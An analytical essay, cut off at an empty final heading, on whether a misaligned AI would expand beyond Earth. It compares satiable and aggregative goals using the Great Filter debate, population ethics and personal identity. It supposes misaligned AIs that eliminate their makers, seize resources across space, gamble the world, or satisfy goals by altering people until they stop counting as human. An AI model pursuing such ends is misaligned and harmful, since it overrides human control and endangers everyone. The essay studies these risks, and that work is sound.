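# Would an AI with goals about humans or Earth stay home? Satiable and aggregative goals compared

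## Why does it matter whether a misaligned AI would stay on its home planet?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. People worry most about one powerful enough to act on those goals with nobody able to stop it. Much of the debate about such systems concerns what would happen to people on Earth, and what would happen to the rest of the universe is a less familiar question. Some goals would give an AI a reason to take over as many other planets and stars as it could reach. Others, especially those that concern only one planet or one group of people, seem to give it no reason to leave home.

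Whether a misaligned AI would stay home affects how much is at stake. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the possible loss partly by the huge number of lives the reachable universe could support, which assumes that the AI would expand and take it over. The answer also bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations.

### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

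In 1950, while discussing interstellar travel with colleagues over lunch, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The galaxy has billions of stars that are billions of years older than the Sun. A civilisation that began slightly before ours on that timescale would have had millions of years to get here. Yet nobody has come, and astronomers have found no trace of other civilisations.

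In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills space: a suitable star system, something that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity is at now, and an explosion of colonies. As far as anyone can tell, none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has given rise to such a civilisation, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for everything that makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space.

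Nobody knows which step on the list is the filter. Bostrom (2008) explains in *Where Are They* that it might be behind us, in which case some early step, such as the origin of life, was extremely unlikely and we have already passed it. Or it might be ahead, in which case something stops nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours has, and we should expect it to stop us too. Hanson thinks that finding alien life would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy, and the easier they are, the more of the filter must lie in the later ones.

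This assumes that advanced life would spread and that we would notice, and Hanson argues for both. Only a few members of a society need to want to leave their planet, as long as nobody stops them, and a million years, which is very short on a cosmic scale, gives them plenty of time. They would then have strong reasons to rearrange the places they reach. Solar collectors built from a star's asteroids would change how the star looks from a distance, and more advanced colonists might enclose stars or take them apart. Yet astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see very well using ordinary physics, without assuming any life.

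### AI as a candidate for the filter

A Great Filter that lies ahead of us has to stop almost every civilisation. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Great Filter* (2023) quotes Bostrom's argument that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would get lucky, and some of those would go on to colonise the universe. A dangerous invention is a better candidate, since any civilisation able to reach the stars must first make a long series of inventions, and perhaps they all come upon the same fatal one.

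AI looks like a natural candidate for the Great Filter. Gregory Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), sums up the worry in three claims: AI will soon far exceed human intelligence in every domain, it will then quickly replace humans as the dominant force on the planet, and almost all AIs, even those built with good intentions, will be bad for human flourishing. If that is true of humans, it should also be true of other civilisations, and the sky would be empty because each one built an AI that destroyed it.

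Few people seem to have defended this proposal, and the objection to it has had many more supporters. Bostrom did include AI in his list of candidates. A version of Lewis's essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* was online by December 2012 at LessWrong, a discussion site ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", an older name for misaligned AI). In the comments, one reader asked who had argued for the proposal. The person who had brought it up searched and found many refutations but no defenders. Someone else then found the futurist George Dvorsky and a line in Wikipedia's article on the Fermi paradox.

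### The visibility objection

Hanson raised the objection in a parenthesis that Lewis quotes. Hanson wrote that the hard step may well lie in the distant past, but since nobody knows, we must also allow a substantial chance of a future disaster that would leave us unable or unwilling to make visible use of the resources of space. He added in the parenthesis that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The reasoning has four steps.

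1. The AI survives the civilisation that built it.
2. Whatever the AI is ultimately after, more matter and energy would help it.
3. So the AI spreads from its planet to other stars, much as its makers might have done.
4. If this had happened at all often, either we would see the results or we would not exist, because an AI would have used up our planet before we evolved.

We exist and see no signs of misaligned AIs that spread beyond their home planets, so such AIs have not arisen often. They therefore cannot explain why we see no alien civilizations.

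The wiki entry credits Katja Grace with noticing this, and her post *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010) contains the core of the argument. (A light cone here is the region that something could reach without travelling faster than light.) Grace asks whether each possible disaster would cut the causal path to space colonisation. Human extinction need not cut it, and a superintelligent AI would presumably colonise the stars better than humans could. Hanson had been reading her undergraduate thesis, and his *Beware Future Filters* (2010), posted a day before hers, already names her as the source of the point. He writes that if a powerful unfriendly AI were the filter, "we'd see the paperclips out there", an allusion to the stock example of an AI set on making as many paperclips as possible. Kenzi Amodei later gave the same argument to an online reading group on Bostrom's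 book. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for that group, records her point that, as far as the filter is concerned, an AI that colonises the universe counts as a success, exactly as its makers would have if they had colonised it.

Lewis also argues that the common belief that AI is the great danger is in tension with another common belief, that the filter lies ahead. Let *N* be the number of civilisations in our past universe that reached our stage, and *p* the chance that such a civilisation produces an AI that spreads. The expected number of spreading AIs is then *N* × *p*. With a million civilisations and a chance of one in ten, that is a hundred thousand. Since we see none, we have to lower one of the two numbers. Someone who is sure that AI is the great danger should lower *N* and conclude that civilisations like ours hardly ever arise, so most of the filter is behind us. If they are instead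 sure that the filter lies ahead, they should lower *p* and look for something else that destroys civilisations.

None of this makes AI safe. Lewis gives the example of a universe where one planet in a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) produces intelligent life, and that life has only a one in ten chance of coming through the invention of AI unharmed. The few inhabitants of that universe would see an empty sky, but they should still be very worried about AI.

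The fourth step drew the longest argument at LessWrong. If an AI's probes travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, then even from the far side of the galaxy, a hundred thousand light years away, they would arrive only about a century after the first light that showed them setting out. Almost every young civilisation would see an empty sky until shortly before the probes arrived, so an empty sky would be poor evidence that no such AIs exist. The reply in the thread was that, in that case, nearly all young civilisations should live early, before the galaxy fills up. Ours appeared late, after billions of years in which probes could have come from other stars, and found its own planet untouched. That reply seems right, and the commenter who raised the difficulty admitted to finding our late arrival worrying. But it depends on how one should reason from the fact of one's own existence, which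 is contested, and Lewis says he has not worked that out.

### Final and instrumental goals

The second step, that more matter and energy would help the AI achieve its goals, needs its own argument because Hanson's reasons for expecting civilisations to spread do not carry over to an AI. He expects competition to drive expansion, since groups that stay put lose ground to groups that leave. But he grants that this evolutionary model may not apply to descendants who no longer compete among themselves. A single AI that has eliminated every rival on its planet has no one left to compete with, so it would leave only if its goals gave it a reason to.

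Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to something else. Most people want their children to be well as a final goal and want money as an instrumental one. People with very different final goals still tend to want money because it helps with nearly all of them, and matter and energy would be similarly useful to a powerful AI. An AI that wants paperclips needs metal, and one that wants to prove theorems can always use more computers and the power to run them. Both would have a use for the matter and energy in stars, even though neither wants stars for their own sake.

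The computer scientist Steve Omohundro coined the phrase "basic AI drives" for such pursuits, which he expected to find in AIs with all kinds of goals. A LessWrong commenter treated gathering matter and energy as one of these drives, and inferred that an AI will do it without limit unless its designers write a penalty into its goals. If so, an AI that doesn't expand into space was probably built by someone trying to make a friendly AI.

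Another commenter objected that the drive appears only if the AI's goal can use more energy and lacks what the commenter calls a "small, bounded success condition". This is correct, because an instrumental goal is worth pursuing only while it helps achieve some other goal. A person who has bought everything she wants has no use for more money. In the same way, an AI might leave the stars alone without being forbidden to use them, because they wouldn't help it achieve its goal.

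### Goals with no use for other stars

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go together with almost any level of intelligence. People usually cite it as a warning that a very clever AI need not have decent aims, but it also means that an AI could have goals that would keep it at home. It might value unspoiled nature and count a dismantled star as a loss. It might aim to confine its activities to the solar system, or to use as few resources as it can. It is hard to say how often AIs would end up with such goals, but they are not far-fetched, because a cautious developer might well choose one on purpose.

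Those goals amount to limits on expansion. An AI that cares only about its own planet, or only about its makers, is different. Its goal doesn't forbid expansion, but it may want nothing that other stars contain. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI whose goal requires humans but which isn't allowed to create more of them or cause more to exist. If all the humans die, it has nothing left to do. A member of the reading group made a similar objection to Amodei, that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then expanding across the universe.

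However, such an AI is a filter only if no other species from its planet ever spreads to the stars either. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that Earth should remain fit for life for roughly another 1.5 billion years. A catastrophe that spares most kinds of life, or even just complex cells, leaves time for another clever species to evolve and go to the stars, so it only delays expansion. He suggests that a world government could be a filter if it prevented expansion for as long as life lasts. By the same reasoning, an AI that wiped out its makers and then fell idle would not be a filter unless it had left the planet close to sterile, but one that stayed active and never let its makers or any later species leave would be. Something similar would also have to happen on nearly every planet where a civilisation gets as far as ours.

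So the objection has a gap, and the size of the gap depends on which goals leave an AI with no use for space. Knowing that a goal is only about humans doesn't settle this. Suppose one AI has the final goal "keep the people alive today safe" and another has "make the total of human welfare as large as possible". Both goals are only about humans, and neither includes anything about space.

About eight billion people are alive today, nearly all of them on Earth. Once they are as safe as they can be, a distant galaxy would seem to add nothing, except perhaps as insurance. The goal of keeping them safe at least looks satiable, meaning that finite resources are enough to achieve it in full. The other AI's goal is aggregative, meaning that its value is a sum over individuals, and each additional person with a good life increases the sum. Earth has room for a limited number of people, so if that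 AI can create more elsewhere, it has a use for every star it can reach.

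## What makes a goal satiable or aggregative?

We can distinguish satiable from aggregative goals precisely by treating a goal as a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, its value, which is higher the better the outcome achieves the goal. For any amount of matter and energy, there is a highest value an AI could reach with it. A goal is satiable if this highest value stops rising at some finite amount of resources. With an aggregative goal, it keeps rising as long as more resources can support more individuals, because each individual adds to the sum.

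A satiable goal can require a finite but enormous amount of resources. For example, an AI that wants a statue in orbit around each of a million stars needs a million stars to finish. Other satiable goals require nothing further. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) mentions a digital mind with a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, which was satisfied long before any minds existed.

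Many of the relevant goals concern welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. Specifying such a goal requires three choices: whose welfare counts, whether there is a limit on how much one person's welfare can contribute, and how to combine the contributions, such as by adding them, averaging them, or counting only the worst-off person's. Together, these choices determine whether an AI with the goal would ever run out of uses for new stars.

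### Two formulas and one more star

Suppose an AI wants the people alive today to do well, up to a certain level. Its goal is

*V* = Σ min(*w*ᵢ, *c*), for every person *i* in *F*

Under the capped goal, the value of an outcome, *V*, is the sum (Σ) of min(*w*ᵢ, *c*) over everyone in a fixed group *F*, here the eight billion people alive today. Person *i*'s welfare over their whole life is *w*ᵢ, where zero is a life neither good nor bad for that person, and *c* is the cap. The term min(*w*ᵢ, *c*) is the smaller of the two numbers, so anyone whose welfare is above *c* contributes exactly *c*, and the highest possible value of *V* is eight billion times *c*.

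Now suppose that another AI wants as much welfare as possible, whoever has it:

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ, for every person *i* in *E*

*E* is everyone who ever exists in that outcome. The AI can't change who belongs to *F*, but it can make *E* larger by creating people. We'll call this the total goal.

Let the cap be 100, and suppose that each AI has already brought everyone on Earth to 100. Leaving aside people who have died, both goals then have a value of 800 billion. Each AI can now take over one more star and use it in either of two ways. It can support another eight billion people at 100 each, or it can spend the star's energy on the original eight billion, who would each gain 10 points. (The figures are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.)

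The star adds nothing to the capped goal, because the new people aren't in *F* and the original people are already at the cap. For the total goal, the star adds 800 billion if the AI creates new people and 80 billion if it improves the lives of the original people, so the AI creates new people. Each additional star would add another 800 billion.

The table gives the same calculation for other combinations of the three choices. In each case the AI uses the star in whichever way helps its goal more.

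| Goal | Value with Earth alone | Added by one more star | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over today's eight billion, cap of 100 each | 800 billion | 0 | satiable |
| Sum over today's eight billion, no cap | 800 billion | 80 billion | neither satiable nor aggregative |
| Sum over everyone, no cap | 800 billion | 800 billion | aggregative |
| Sum over everyone, cap of 100 each | 800 billion | 800 billion | aggregative |
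| Sum over everyone, cap of 0 each | 0 | 0 | satiable |
| Average over everyone, cap of 100 each | 100 | 0 | satiable |
| Average over everyone, no cap | 100 | 10 | neither satiable nor aggregative |
| Welfare of the worst-off person, cap of 100 | 100 | 0 | satiable |
| 1 − exp(−*N*), where *N* is billions of good lives | 0.99966 | 0.00034 | bounded, not satiable |

The zeros in the satiable rows depend on Earth being able to bring everyone to the cap. If Earth could only bring everyone to 60, and each star added 10 points per person, an AI with the capped goal would take four stars and then stop.

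Capping the value each person can contribute doesn't make a goal satiable if the AI can keep adding people, because each new person can add up to 100 more. A cap of zero is the exception, because a good life then contributes nothing and a bad life contributes a negative amount. The highest possible value is zero, and the AI reaches it when nobody has a bad life. An AI with this goal would have no reason to create happy people anywhere.

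### A fixed group that can always use more

A goal about only the eight billion people alive today covers a fixed number of people, but it is satiable only if there is also a limit on how well their lives can go. Biology seems to set such a limit, since people can live only so long and feel only so much joy, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. An AI that served ordinary biological humans might therefore run out of things to do for them even if its goal contained no cap.

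A powerful AI could change people so that they benefit from more resources. Shulman and Bostrom list ways a digital mind could get more welfare out of resources than any human can, and they note that some of these might be open to enhanced humans, or to humans whose minds run on computers. One way is to run faster. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, but they expect speed to increase almost in proportion to the hardware until it approaches the limits of technology. If the eight billion people alive today became digital minds, adding computers could keep giving them more years of experience.

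Pleasure might also become much more intense. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal can add nearly as many, so evolution would tend to favor making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build minds without that imbalance, and without the boredom that dulls human enjoyment. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier called such a being a "utility monster".

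An AI with an uncapped goal about a fixed group could thus have a use for every star it could reach, without creating any new people. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity, and someone who was no longer person *i* would no longer contribute to a sum over *F*. This may limit how far the AI can redesign people's feelings, but it seems to put much less of a limit on how long or how fast they live.

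The paper defines a super-beneficiary as a single being, yet the first item on its list is how quickly digital minds could reproduce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this conflates one being who outweighs us with a crowd that outweighs us by numbers. The objection is right, and the distinction matters for an AI's goals because an AI that cares only about a fixed group has no use for fast reproduction but could find faster minds very useful.

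The total goal doesn't necessarily produce a large population, either. According to Shulman and Bostrom, if welfare grows faster than the resources minds require as they get bigger, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would. An AI with the total goal would need all the stars in both cases, but only the second would involve a large population.

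### Total and average views

Philosophers have long debated these formulas as ways to judge whether one population is better than another. The total view, like the total goal, ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, observes that this would make it a duty to increase a community's numbers even if every member became less happy, as long as the total went up at all. He thought this conclusion was quite certainly wrong.

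The same arithmetic applies to an AI. Suppose one star could support either eight billion people at 100 or 800 billion people at 2. The larger population would have a total of 1,600 billion and the smaller one 800 billion, so an AI with the total goal would choose the larger population, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the moral version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Kitcher, in *Parfit's Puzzle*, discusses it alongside a problem with the average view, which can rank a world of one or two very happy people above a world of billions.

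The average view gives an AI no general reason to add people. If eight billion people on Earth each have a happiness level of 100 and the AI adds eight billion more at 100, the average doesn't change. If the new people were at 80, the average would fall to 90. But the average would rise if they were happier than the existing people, and Jan Narveson was suspicious of that kind of gain.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, imagines a king who announces that the happiness of his country, Fervia, is about to increase greatly. A city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of it. The average will go up, but no current Fervian will be happier, and Narveson accuses the king of deceiving them. The word "Fervians" refers to one group at the start of the king's argument and to a larger one at the end. An AI that aimed to raise Fervia's average happiness would have a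 reason to annex the Martian city or build one like it, but an AI that cared only about the original Fervians would not.

An AI that aims to raise the average value of lives can still have a reason to add people if the average covers everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Suppose 100 billion people have already died after lives worth 20 points each, and today's eight billion have lives worth 100, the most any life can be worth. The average is then about 26. The AI can't improve the lives of the dead, but adding another eight billion people at 100 raises the average to about 31. Each further batch brings the average closer to 100 without ever reaching it, so the AI would have a reason to fill space with people. Averaging removes the reason to grow only if the average leaves out lives that are over, or if those lives were no worse than the new ones would be.

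A goal that depends only on the worst-off person is safer in this respect, because adding people can never raise the lowest score. If the worst life is already over, nothing can raise that score, and the AI can only avoid making someone else even worse off.

### Person-affecting views

Narveson defends utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges people to have as many happy children as they can. He restates its aim as the claim that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A couple who stay childless don't break this rule, because there is no child they have failed to make happy. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones. Narveson replies that this preference is a matter of taste, like preferring larger cities.

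He later put the idea in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality, thinks it is our most common intuition on the subject, and shares it. *The Value of a Person* states a precise version for cases where two outcomes differ by one extra person with a good life. The ranking depends only on how good each outcome is for the people who exist in both, so the extra person's own good life counts neither for nor against. If this is extended to larger numbers, a star full of new people has no value in itself, because none of them would exist if the AI stayed home.

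Views like this are called person-affecting because they judge an act by whether it makes things better or worse for particular people. They resemble a goal about a fixed group, but they are not the same as the capped goal. Under Narveson's formula, we should make people as happy as possible, with no upper limit, so an AI that followed it might still want every star for the sake of people who already exist. The group can also grow, because each new person counts like anyone else once they exist. An AI with this goal would have no direct reason to create people, but it would need more resources whenever people had children.

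In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit argues against the person-affecting view by comparing two social policies. One makes life slightly better for the next three generations but much worse for several later ones. The choice of policy affects who marries whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations the people born under one policy would never have existed under the other. The first policy therefore doesn't make anyone in those later generations worse off than they would have been. A person-affecting principle doesn't count their worse lives against it, a result Parfit calls indefensible.

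The objection is strong as ethics but has no force as a prediction about AI, because an AI's goal doesn't need to be morally defensible. Parfit's argument does show how such an AI would behave. If the AI counts only people who will exist whatever it does, hardly anyone born more than a few generations from now would count, and in the long run its goal would be close to a goal about the people alive at the start.

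Peter Singer, another philosopher, tried to repair the principle by fixing the number of people who count and letting their identities vary. In one form of the proposal, as Parfit reconstructs it, that number, N, is the smallest population the next generation could have, and we judge each outcome by how well off its N best-off people would be. Suppose doubling the population would lower the average quality of life but make the luckier half better off than everyone was before. Under the principle, the population should double. The smallest possible next generation is then twice as large, and under the principle the population should double again. Parfit shows that if every generation follows the principle, the population keeps growing and the quality of life keeps falling. An AI that kept updating N in this way would have a reason to expand, even though its goal would concern only a limited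 number of people at any one time.

Narveson thinks we have a duty not to have a child who we know would be miserable, but no duty to have one who would be happy. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* defends this asymmetry at length. The sum with a cap of zero is asymmetric in the same way, because a new miserable life lowers it but a new happy one adds nothing. Shulman and Bostrom describe a variant in which the future's total welfare must not end up below zero, so enough happy lives can make up for miserable ones. That goal is satiable too, but an AI that couldn't undo some great quantity of suffering might have to create an enormous number of happy people to bring the total back up to zero.

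It might be hard to tell which of these goals an AI had by watching it look after people on Earth. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes choices in which the same people will exist whatever we do from choices that affect who exists or how many people do. In the first kind, person-affecting principles lead to the same conclusions as impersonal ones, which rank outcomes without considering whom they are better or worse for. Under both, for example, we should cure the sick. The conclusions can differ when a choice changes who will exist, and an AI able to create people would face such choices all the time.

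### Goals with a ceiling

The last row of the table shows a goal whose value can never go above 1. *N* is the number of people with good lives, in billions, and exp(−*N*) shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With eight billion such people the value is 0.99966. A second star with eight billion more adds about 0.00034, and a third adds roughly 0.0000001. The gains never reach zero, so the goal is bounded but not satiable. If expanding sacrifices nothing the AI cares about, and the AI always takes the best option it can find, even a tiny gain is enough reason to expand. An AI that accepts any good enough result might stay home.

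*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, discusses moral views that add up everyone's welfare and then apply a function that always rises but has an upper limit. The paper argues that such a view may recommend the same acts as a view with no limit if there are already enormous numbers of people elsewhere in the universe. Anything we do would then change the total only slightly, and the function is nearly a straight line over such a small change.

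Whether the paper's argument works depends on how value rises with the number of good lives. Suppose an AI must choose between adding eight billion good lives for certain and taking an even chance of adding twenty billion or none. The gamble adds ten billion on average, so an AI that values the total number of good lives takes it. Now suppose the value is *N*/(*N* + 1), which has a ceiling of 1, where *N* is the number of good lives in billions. If nobody else exists, the certain option gives 0.89 and the gamble about 0.48, so the AI prefers the certain option. If a million billion people already live elsewhere, the curve is almost straight and the AI prefers the gamble, as the paper's argument predicts. With 1 − exp(−*N*), however, the existing people shrink both gains by the same factor, so the AI prefers the certain option however many of them there are.

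If the goal counted only humans, the choice would depend on the existing human population and not on aliens. For some curves, an AI would become more willing to gamble as that population grew.

### Betting the world

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) use a similar contrast in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They describe "resource-satiable values", which a very rich society could satisfy with a small part of its wealth. For example, if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, five per cent of it would pay everyone 40,000 dollars a year. They use the idea more loosely than the definition above, since they are also interested in values that wealth can nearly satisfy in full, and many bounded goals would fit that description.

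Most people would much rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a ten per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a ninety per cent chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so somebody who valued power in proportion to the number of lives would have no preference. Most people prefer the certain option because control over their own life matters to them far more than control over the next nine.

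A bet on the whole world shows the same difference between AIs. Suppose Earth's eight billion people each score 100, and an AI can toss a coin. Heads gives it a second world just like the first, and tails destroys everything. Under the total goal, refusing is worth 800 billion. Tossing is worth half of 1,600 billion, which is also 800 billion, so the AI is indifferent. If the chance of heads were 51 per cent, tossing would be worth 816 billion, and the AI would take the bet.

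If the AI could then bet everything again on the same terms, it would. After ten rounds it would have about a 1 in 840 chance of owning 1,024 worlds, and otherwise it would own nothing. The expected value would be about 1.22 worlds, more than the one it started with.

Under the capped goal, the second world adds no value, so a fair coin toss is worth only 400 billion. The AI would refuse the bet at a 51 per cent chance of winning, and even at 99.99 per cent. With the goal 1 − exp(−*N*), the AI would also refuse the fair coin, but it would accept the bet if the risk of losing everything were below about one in 3,000. So an AI with a bounded goal might risk everyone's lives for a second Earth, while an AI whose satiable goal is already met on Earth would accept no risk for one.

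*Beyond Existential Risk* tests human intuitions with a more extreme bet. We can either have a utopia of a hundred billion happy people for certain, or accept a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better future. The paper reports the common-sense judgement that no future is good enough to justify the risk. On the total view, a future more than a thousand times better than the utopia would justify it. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that at least 10¹⁸ stars are within reach, so if each could support a population like that utopia's, the gamble would be worth at least 10¹⁵ utopias. If the common-sense judgement is right, the value of human welfare has something like a ceiling for most of us, and an AI with the total goal would judge the bet differently.

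### Goals that mix the two

Satiable values need only limited resources, so resources can often be split between satiable and aggregative values with little loss to either. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human point of view, the split might be more than 90 per cent as desirable as humans having everything, because 0.01 per cent of such vast wealth would still be far more than people have today.

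One agent can have both kinds of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the idea that people's preferences have the form *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *U* is how well someone's preferences are met, *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. The benefit *f* rises more and more slowly with spending, while *g* rises roughly in proportion to it. A poor person with these preferences would spend nearly everything on themselves. As they got richer, each further unit of *x* would add less, until nearly all their additional spending went to *y*, even if they cared about *y* only a little. The paper adds that the proportional part need not be moral and might be something like a collector's wish for more stamps.

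The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is mostly satiable. Suppose it values the capped goal plus one millionth of the total goal. While Earth's eight billion people were still below the cap, it would do nearly everything for them and would be hard to distinguish from an AI with only the capped goal. Once they had all reached 100, another star would add nothing to the capped part, but it would add one millionth of 800 billion, or 800,000, to the part based on the total. With a weight of one billionth, the gain would still be 800.

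## Whom does the goal refer to, and can that group grow?

An AI that wants humans to do well might care only about the people alive today, as in the capped goal, or about everyone who ever exists, as in the total goal. The word "human" fits both goals, so it doesn't by itself limit how many people the AI could care about or how many planets it could use for them. The word "Earth" is more restrictive, but it is also ambiguous.

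### Names and descriptions

Suppose a woman wants to protect the oldest tree in her village, which she thinks is a certain oak, and a botanist then shows that a yew is older. If she cares about that particular oak, she will keep protecting it. Philosophers call this kind of desire *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". If she cares about whichever tree is oldest, she will switch to the yew. They call this kind *de dicto*, "about what is said".

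The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a related distinction between names and most descriptions. He coined the term "rigid designator" for an expression that refers to the same object in every possible situation where that object exists, and never to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of Venus, which people named "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening. "The brightest object in the evening sky apart from the Moon" also refers to Venus. But if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have referred to Mars, while "Hesperus" would still have referred to Venus. What the description refers to can also change over time, for instance when a passing comet outshines Venus.

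An AI choosing between possible futures has to work out who counts in each of them. On the fixed-group reading of its goal, "humans" refers to a set list of individuals, and nobody made later can join. On the open-group reading, the word covers whatever fits the description, including people or copies that the AI makes.

Kripke's distinction doesn't match these two readings exactly. Only a goal about particular individuals fixes the group, but philosophers often treat words for natural kinds, such as "tiger", as rigid too. "Tiger" may refer to the same species in every possible situation, but the species still gains members whenever a tigress has cubs. If "human" is rigid in this way, the AI can make more humans, though it can't make dolphins count as human.

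The word "now" raises a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers since David Kaplan have usually treated "now" as rigid, so that it refers to the time when somebody says it. A goal of protecting "the people alive now" would then cover only those alive when the developers wrote it. But the same wording could also produce an AI that checks every morning who is alive, adding each newborn to the group and dropping anyone who has died.

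### Five groups or places a goal might refer to

The narrowest goal is about a list of named individuals. The AI can't add to the list, unless copies count as the people they are copied from, and nobody replaces those who die. If death from old age doesn't count as a harm, the AI's work ends when the last person on the list dies. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so an AI guarding everyone alive today would probably be finished in a little over a century. If death from old age does count, the AI has to stop people from ageing and protect them from every other cause of death. "Keep these people safe" would then mean making eight billion people immortal, and they would need energy for as long as they lived.

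A goal about the AI's creators covers a fixed group if it refers to the particular engineers who built it. That group is a shorter list of names, and the AI faces the same choice between losing its purpose and keeping them alive. But the group can grow if "my creators" is a description. Engineers who retrain the AI later might join it, and an AI that rewrote its own code might count as one of its own creators. If the creator is a company, it can grow by hiring people or buying other firms. An AI with a goal about that company could still have a purpose after every engineer who built it had died, but it could lose its purpose during their lifetimes if the company went bankrupt.

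"The human species and its descendants" is an open group. An AI could enlarge it by helping people have more children or by cloning them, and deaths don't end it as long as births continue. But the AI needs a further reason to enlarge the group, such as an aggregative goal. If the goal is only that humanity never dies out, one population large enough to sustain itself is enough, and a trillion more people would help only as insurance.

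Defining humans by descent also gives odd results. Biologists who classify animals by ancestry count birds as dinosaurs. By the same rule, our descendants a hundred million years from now would still be human, whatever they looked like, but aliens exactly like us would not. A digital simulation of a person is a hard case, since it comes from a human but not by birth.

The AI's goal might instead count anything with a mind that works like a human mind. The aliens would then count as human, but descendants whose minds had changed enough would not. A simulation that thought and felt as we do would also count, so an AI could enlarge the group about as fast as it could build computers. If a digital member died, the AI could start another from a stored file. It could also shrink the group by altering people until they no longer fit the description. If its goal is that no human suffers, turning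 a suffering person into something that doesn't count as human would satisfy the goal as well as curing them would. If the goal referred to a list of named people, this would not work unless the change was so great that the person no longer existed.

A goal can also refer to a place. An AI that values forests on Earth gains nothing by planting them on Mars, even if it makes Mars closely resemble Earth. It can't make a second Earth, although it might enlarge the existing one. Thousands of tonnes of dust fall on Earth from space every year, and it remains the same planet. Perhaps it would still be Earth if an AI added the Moon to it. If something destroyed Earth, the AI would have nothing left to look after. "The people on Earth", however, describes a changing population. People join it when they are born on Earth and leave it if they move to Mars, and the group doesn't end when its present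 members die.

### Is a copy of a guarded person that person?

A list of names firmly limits a group's size only if nobody on the list can exist more than once. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner, and many people would say the traveller has survived. In another version, the scanner doesn't destroy the original, so the traveller on Earth can talk to the replica on Mars. They can't both be identical to the person who stepped into the scanner, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are two people.

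What an AI could do with such a machine depends on how its goal defines personal identity. If the goal defines a person as a particular living body, a replica is always somebody else, so the group can't grow and the AI can't save anyone by copying them.

If a person instead survives wherever their memories and character continue, provided they continue in only one place, the AI could move each guarded person into a computer. It could keep a backup and start that backup if the computer failed. The people on the list might then live for an extremely long time, but their number would never grow.

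Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity. One person can have these relations to several later people. An AI whose goal followed Parfit might care about every copy of a person as much as about the original, so a goal about eight billion named people could grow to cover trillions of minds.

Some philosophers go further and think that an individual exists only for an instant. What we call one person is then a series of momentary stages, each similar to the one before and connected to it in space and time or by cause and effect. A name applies to the whole series, and there is no obvious reason why the series couldn't split in two, with both branches keeping the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Quinn's objection that, on this account, being told you will be around tomorrow means only that somebody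 similar will be, which should give you no comfort. If Quinn is right, an AI's promise to preserve someone as a copy should not reassure that person. The AI would still follow the account of identity in its goal, even if that account was wrong.

Even an AI that counts copies may have no reason to make many of them. Suppose its goal caps each person's contribution at 100, as described earlier. If all the copies of one woman share a single cap and her original life is already worth 100, further copies add nothing. If there is no cap, or if each copy has its own, a thousand happy copies might contribute a thousand times as much as one. The AI would then have as much reason to seek resources from other stars as if it could create new people.

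An AI that only wants nobody on a list of people to come to harm has a reason not to copy them, since each copy is another person who could be harmed. If it instead wants a particular woman to survive, one copy of her is enough, and any more would only be backups.

### Goals of service

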